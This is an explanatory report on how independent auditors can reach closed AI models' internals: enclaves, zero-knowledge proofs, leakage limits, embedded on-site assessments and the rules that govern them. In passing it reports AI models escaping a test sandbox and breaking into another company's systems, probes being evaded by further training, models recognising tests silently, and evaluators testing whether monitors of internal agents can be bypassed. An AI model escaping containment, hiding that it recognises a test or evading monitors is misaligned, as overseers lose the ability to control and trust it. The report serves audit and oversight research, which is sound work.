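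Intel and AMD replied that their products' security model doesn't cover attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection seems right for audits, because the two sides use an enclave to avoid having to trust the machine's owner.

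Who bears the risk depends on where the enclave is. If it's in the auditor's office or another company's data centre, the developer's weights are at risk. If it's in the developer's own building, the weights are about as safe as they were before the audit, but the developer might be able to read the auditor's prompts or forge the result. In the Gemini pilots, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the secrecy of the prompts depended partly on nobody at Google tampering with the servers. Google would be very unlikely to do this just to read test prompts, but a developer might be more tempted if a bad result could block an important release.

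Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a forged result less of a worry but theft more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the secrets.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly on secret numbers without revealing them. The auditor has to trust only the cryptography, not the developer or any hardware.

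Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system of this kind called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights, which prevent it from secretly swapping them later. It also publishes a proof that training on this data produced these weights. The auditor then sends a function *F*, which might check whether any training image closely resembles a photographer's work. The developer calculates

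result = *F*(training data, weights)

and publishes the result with a proof that it used the original data and weights.

Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested image classifiers called MobileNets, which are small enough for phones, and a small film recommender. For the full-size MobileNet, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. Audits cost from $0.42, for a rough check of whether the recommender was suppressing a film, to $8,456, for an audit that required training the recommender twice. They compare the higher figure with an average of $13 million for a large American company's financial audit, but this comparison favors their method because the recommender is tiny.

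They also considered multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate something together without showing one another their data. They estimated that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, could require up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still impractical for large language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says researchers are still trying to extend proofs of training beyond toy examples. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which people will trust only cryptography and want evidence they can check again later, and enclaves where people are willing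 to trust hardware.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't keep the test secret, because the developer sees the auditor's function, *F*. The result can also reveal a lot. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that *F* could output the training data, in which case a developer would presumably refuse to take part.

| Design | Largest model reported | Reported cost | Whom the two sides must trust | Leak left open |
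|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded analysis tool | None, since Shevlane only proposed it | None | The auditor trusts the developer | The results, and the auditor's methods |
| NNsight and NDIF | Llama 3.1 405B | A roughly constant delay per experiment | Both trust whoever runs the service | Any values the researcher saves, and the architecture |
| Enclave without a graphics processor | Llama-3.1-8B with four-bit weights | 2.2 times the cost of the same kind of processor alone | Both trust the hardware's maker | The published score |
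| Enclave with a graphics processor | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Less than 5% slowdown, cited in the 2024 trial | Both trust the chipmakers and anyone who can open the server | The output of the approved code |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | MobileNet v2 | Up to 328 seconds per image for one training step | Both trust the cryptography | The result of *F*, the architecture and the auditor's test |

### Limits on what the results reveal

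A developer can calculate the most that an audit's results could reveal:

information released ≤ number of results × bits in each result

An accuracy rounded to a whole percentage point has 101 possible values, so it contains less than 7 bits. A million such figures would take up less than 1 MB, while the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 16 GB at two bytes each. An auditor who receives only small results therefore can't copy most of the weights, whatever the auditor's program does. But two accuracy figures could reveal the length of the model's vectors, so a developer who wants to protect small secrets also has to check what the program calculates.

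The table compares several ways to limit what gets out.

| Limit | What it mainly protects | What the audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Return only totals and averages | Weights, activations and individual conversations | The odd cases that show what a probe is responding to |
| Return a probe's score for each prompt | Most of the weights and activations | Any pattern in the activations that the probe doesn't measure |
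| Add random noise | Fine detail in the results | Precision, especially about rare events |
| Cap the number of results | Anything that takes many results to recover | Repeated and exploratory tests |
| Log and review queries | Anything a reviewer would notice someone taking | The secrecy of the auditor's prompts and methods |
| Use differential privacy | People whose records are in the data | Precision, especially with few records |

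Adding noise alone is a weak defence because an auditor can repeat a measurement and average the results. If the noise is fresh each time, 100 repeats reduce its effect by a factor of 10. The developer can prevent this by always returning the same result for the same measurement, or by capping the number of measurements. But a cap designed for a simple benchmark would be far too low for an automated audit like AuditBench.

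Logging conflicts with double-blind testing. Google couldn't see the prompts or responses in the Gemini pilots, so it couldn't have checked them for signs that an evaluator was trying to copy the model's abilities. In such a test, a developer can instead have the enclave's software limit the number of queries, which doesn't require anyone to read them.

Differential privacy is a more careful way of adding noise. It guarantees that, for any possible result,

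probability with a person's record ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. To release the share of *n* conversations that a fixed probe flags, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/(*n* × ε). If the auditor wants several results, the total ε has to be split among them, so each becomes noisier. The noise protects the people in the data but not the weights, which affect every result however many records there are.

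### Following a deception probe through an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model's activations show when it is being deceptive. The auditor writes 2,000 short scenarios, half with honest answers and half with deceptive ones, and a program to train a probe. After testing the program on an open model, the auditor sends it to the developer with the scenarios. The developer's engineers check that the program outputs only the agreed figures, then run it where the weights are stored, as in Shevlane's proposal.

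For each scenario, the program records the activations *a* at one layer. It uses half the scenarios to learn a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b*, which give the probe's score:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

The probe labels an answer deceptive if the score is above zero. The program then tests the probe on the other 1,000 scenarios and returns its accuracy, say 95%. The recorded vectors stay on the developer's servers. They total about 33 MB if each has 8,192 numbers, as in the earlier example of exporting activations. The accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the auditor loses very little information if it is rounded to a whole percentage point.

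However, the accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe detects deception. In the sandbagging game, double negatives set off the blue team's deception probes. The auditor should therefore include extra sets of honest answers, some with double negatives and some from fiction, and ask for the false-alarm rate on each. Ten more figures would add fewer than 70 bits to what the developer returns. The auditor has to plan these checks in advance, unless the developer stores the activations until the audit ends. To make this easier, the developer could also return the score for each scenario, about 4 KB in all, so that the auditor can see which ones the probe misclassified.

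The false-alarm rate matters even more in ordinary use. Suppose the probe flags 95% of deceptive conversations and 5% of honest ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 95 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, so a probe with 95% accuracy could be almost useless for monitoring.

To measure how often the probe raises alarms in practice, the developer could run the finished probe on customers' conversations and release only the percentage it flags. With 1,000 conversations and ε = 0.1, differential privacy would add noise averaging one percentage point, which would hide a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 100,000 conversations, the noise would average only 0.01 percentage points, so the developer could protect its customers while barely affecting the audit.

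The auditor still has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. The developer also ends up with the scenarios and the probe, and could train its next model until the probe no longer flags it. The auditor could withhold some scenarios to test that model, or run the whole analysis in an enclave, where the attestation would identify the model and the developer would see neither the scenarios nor the probe.

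## On-site audits, contracts and law

Enclaves and remote tools keep the auditor away from the model and control what the auditor receives. A developer can instead let the auditor into its offices, under supervision and a contract. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought evaluating models on a developer's premises was preferable but unfeasible. A year later, METR had an evaluator working on Anthropic's internal systems. In September 2026, Tlaie co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which urged developers to start hosting such audits immediately.

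The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and its lead author, Jacob Charnock, also led the work that proposed access levels AL1 to AL3. The paper defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get roughly the access that an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. This differs from white-box access, because an employee who checks how the company monitors its AI agents may never look at an activation. An embedded evaluator could therefore see a great deal of the company while seeing very little of the model's internals.

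### How working on site changes the risk

A remote auditor logs in from outside, often from a laptop the developer doesn't manage. An on-site auditor can use the developer's computer on a restricted network and leave it there at night, so the auditor's organisation holds no saved activations for anyone to steal. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect on-site work to allow stronger physical controls than remote work on the same systems.

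On-site audits also make deliberate theft harder if the thief wants something large. Copying terabytes of weights requires a network connection or a storage device, and the developer can control both in its own building. Raw activations are bulky too, but an on-site auditor can explore them without the developer relaxing its limit on outgoing data.

Small secrets are harder to protect, since an evaluator might learn one by walking past a whiteboard showing the design of the next model, or by hearing over lunch which training method had failed. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators may pose a greater risk to intellectual property than remote ones, because they are likely to come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. The paper suggests that developers vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them physically away from work unrelated to the audit and limit what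 they take off site. It also suggests cooling-off periods, which restrict where an evaluator can work for some time after the audit.

A cooling-off period can't make anyone forget a secret, but it can let the secret go out of date. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, the rate RAND reported, then after a one-year wait:

computing power needed = (1/2)^(12/8) ≈ 35% of the original amount

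A rival who hired the evaluator after a one-year wait would learn methods that need nearly three times as much computing power as the current ones. One year is only an illustration, and some insights will stay useful for much longer. Long waits would also make it harder to recruit evaluators, since AI companies often want to hire the people who can do this work.

Auditing on site therefore probably lowers the risk to the weights but raises the risk to trade secrets. This is an inference from how offices and networks work, because there have been too few on-site audits to compare their leaks with those of remote audits.

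The main argument for embedding auditors is that they can find problems that outside auditors can't. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models", but many of the risks that now worry auditors also depend on the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that a misaligned model might do harm inside the company long before its release, and that an outsider with only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does.

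### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that an outsider with inside access can find problems the company has missed, but it provides little evidence about the value of access to activations, since the evaluator was testing monitors.

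For its next embedded assessment, METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material to analyse that they had to leave a substantial part of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

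Any customer can query a model that is on sale, so in this respect the on-site investigators had less than ordinary black-box access. Working on the developer's premises makes deep access safer to grant, but it does not guarantee that the developer will grant it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

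### The terms of OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting the internals of AI models. The table shows what each will do, based on the parts of the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

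| Assessor | Question | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training, and can it help with debugging and alignment? | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |
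| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | Answers from saved versions, records of training and tests, and monitoring records, all for that one run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

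Apollo's pilot is much larger than METR's first one, which spent three person-weeks on Anthropic's monitors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks. Apollo should therefore have enough staff time to investigate thoroughly, if it gets the access.

Goodfire's pilot is the most relevant of the four to activations, because it is the only one whose described task centres on a model's internals. It looks like a step towards giving outsiders white-box access to a closed model, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI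 had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

The work could still make OpenAI's models safer. But auditors also want activations to check a developer's claims about its own model. Goodfire will help with that only if it publishes findings that OpenAI might not have chosen to publish.

#### Equipment, vetting and pay

Transluce describes its contract in the most detail. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

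Vetting is a sensible defence against a malicious auditor, and RUSI's account controls would be incomplete without it. But it also gives the developer influence over who audits it. A company could reject a persistent critic by claiming a conflict of interest, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the objection was genuine. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing how many of its proposed staff the developer rejected and the general reasons.

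Money can compromise an auditor as well. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing. AVERI, which tested Gemini in the enclave pilot, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Unpaid audits avoid an obvious conflict of interest, but donors might not want to fund them for every major model. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested that AI companies could pay into a common fund.

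#### Talking to employees

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

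This rule could seriously weaken an audit. Employees who have noticed a problem that managers would rather ignore are some of the most useful people an auditor could talk to, but they are especially unlikely to come forward if the company will hear about it. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from casually revealing the design of its next model. But it could protect that interest by requiring evaluators to keep these conversations confidential, as it presumably does with everything else they see.

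#### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

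Transluce has similar terms. It controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version, so at least some people outside the company's management will see the evidence. Transluce can also take disagreements to that committee.

These terms seem somewhat better for the evaluator than those for METR's Frontier Risk Report, where each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. But Transluce's contract has one much stricter rule, which forbids it to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one. Embedded auditors are there largely because internal models can cause harm before the public knows about them. If Transluce found that the internal model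 was deceptive, it could tell the committee but not the public.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, rejected this as a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen said the company was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing.

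Apollo set out to assess the four claims about subversion that it had listed in October. Records from one part of one model's training could help show that training didn't reward subversion, at least in that model. But finding out whether OpenAI's agents had tried to subvert their developer while doing real work would require logs of that work. If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

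Chen's answer may be consistent with this. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may intend to give Apollo more access later, and the announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages. But the access it listed explicitly for the first stage included several models, test results and monitoring systems, so OpenAI would have to explain why Apollo's initial access was narrower than that. As of 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating.

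The pilot had already fallen short of what many people expected. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for those investigating the Hugging Face incident, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he isn't a neutral witness. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

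The disagreement is public partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work. Without that right, Apollo could have published a narrow report that readers took for a broad one.

### Theft, trade secrets or publicity

Developers have strong reasons to guard their weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* lists the cost of training, national security and the danger of misuse. If these were the main reasons for limiting audits, the limits would probably fall mostly on accounts, equipment and bulk data. Some limits are of this kind, such as the rule that Transluce's staff use OpenAI's devices.

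Most of the limits in the terms that Apollo and Transluce describe can't have much to do with protecting weights. Nobody can rebuild a model from a conversation with an engineer or a month of Slack messages, though either could reveal how the company trains its models. The stated reasons are mainly about trade secrets. The redaction terms refer to intellectual property and confidential information, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence on the pace of its research.

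It is harder to tell whether a company restricts auditors to avoid bad publicity, because it is unlikely to give that as a reason. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties that could harm their reputation or lead to legal trouble. Apollo's contract forbids redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but the ban on publishing results about internal models has no such exception. A statement that an unnamed model deceived its testers in 3% of cases would reveal almost nothing about its weights and little about its design, so the ban protects OpenAI's reputation at least as much as its technology, whether or not that was the intention.

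One of the seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI set out in September is that developers should have time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is clearly right for a security hole, since attackers could use an early report to find it. It makes less sense for a finding that the company has no monitoring in some area and doesn't plan to add any. A fixed deadline would suit both cases, because the company would have time to make repairs but couldn't delay the report indefinitely.

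Better technology would therefore remove only some of these limits. An enclave can protect weights and activations from an auditor, which would weaken the security argument against white-box analysis. But an enclave wouldn't have determined whether Apollo could look at more than one model's training, or whether an engineer could speak privately with Apollo's evaluators.

### What the rules require

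AI developers have more say over inspectors' access than companies in many other industries do. Charnock and colleagues usefully compare embedded assessments to on-site inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, but American law gives those inspectors the right to enter. OpenAI invited the AI evaluators, and when Transluce asks for more access during its pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

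#### The EU Code of Practice

Among the main rules and standards, only the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mentions activations, gradients and logits by name. Under Appendix 3.4 of its safety and security chapter, developers should give the teams that evaluate a model the access they need, including access to these signals where appropriate.

Appendix 3.5 generally requires companies that have signed the Code to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", and those evaluations must follow Appendix 3. Appendix 3.4 is part of Appendix 3, so the natural reading is that external evaluators can also receive activations, gradients and logits.

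But the Code doesn't require a developer to provide these signals in every audit. An evaluator might ask for activations to check whether a model recognises tests without saying so. The developer could reply that raw reasoning is enough, or that the security risk makes activations inappropriate. The evaluator could cite Anthropic's finding that reasoning text missed most such cases in Mythos Preview, and might well have the better argument. But the developer decides first, and the audit would probably be over before a regulator could investigate.

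#### Illinois SB 315

According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315, a 2026 measure, requires "large frontier developers" to publish frameworks that explain, among other things, how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that section of SB 315.

The annual audit examines whether the developer published a framework and followed it, which an auditor can check without running the model. This is different from what the EU Code examines, though the audit sounds stronger than anything in the Code. If the framework promised outside evaluators no more than black-box access, the developer could apparently pass the audit without giving anyone access to activations. Because the framework must be published, customers or lawmakers could at least see that choice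 and compare it with what other companies offer.

#### Standards and assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for their work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined some minimum conditions for making them credible. OpenAI's remark about the lack of standards is therefore a little too strong, although no standard is well established yet.

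A standard of this kind works through reputation. Evaluators can refuse to work under conditions that fall short of it, or accept them and report the shortfall. Neither forces a developer to provide activations, and the developer can look for another evaluator that asks for less. The standard will therefore have more effect if most respected evaluators adopt it.

In January 2026, specialists in AI auditing proposed another approach, with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The AALs describe how rigorous an audit is, and so how much confidence it deserves, while the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an auditor can see and do.

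The assurance levels could reduce the confusion caused by calling two very different examinations independent audits. A developer that allowed only a brief look could still advertise the audit, but would receive a lower rating. Under the scheme, the developer chooses the level unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires a particular one.

| Rule or standard | Whom it covers | What it asks for | What the developer still decides |
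|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.4 | Teams evaluating the models of companies that signed the Code | Access that can include activations, gradients and logits | Which signals are appropriate |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Companies that signed the Code, and their outside evaluators | Evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders | Which evaluators to appoint |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published approach to third-party assessment and a yearly compliance audit | How much access the approach offers |
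| AEF-1 | Evaluators who adopt it, and developers who agree to it | Minimum operating conditions | Whether to agree |
| AI Assurance Levels | Anyone who adopts the scale | A common measure of how rigorous an audit is | Which level to aim for |

According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, argues that rules on AI audits require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Tryens wants policymakers to require deep access through secure technology such as enclaves. If a rule requires security without specifying how to provide it, the easiest way for a developer to comply is to refuse access, since activations it never shares can't leak during an audit.

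Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should by default receive any additional information they ask for, unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. A regulator could write this rule into the EU Code's Appendix 3.4 without deciding in advance which signals every audit needs. A developer worried about theft would then have to explain, for instance, why an auditor couldn't examine activations on a company computer in the company's building and leave with only the results.
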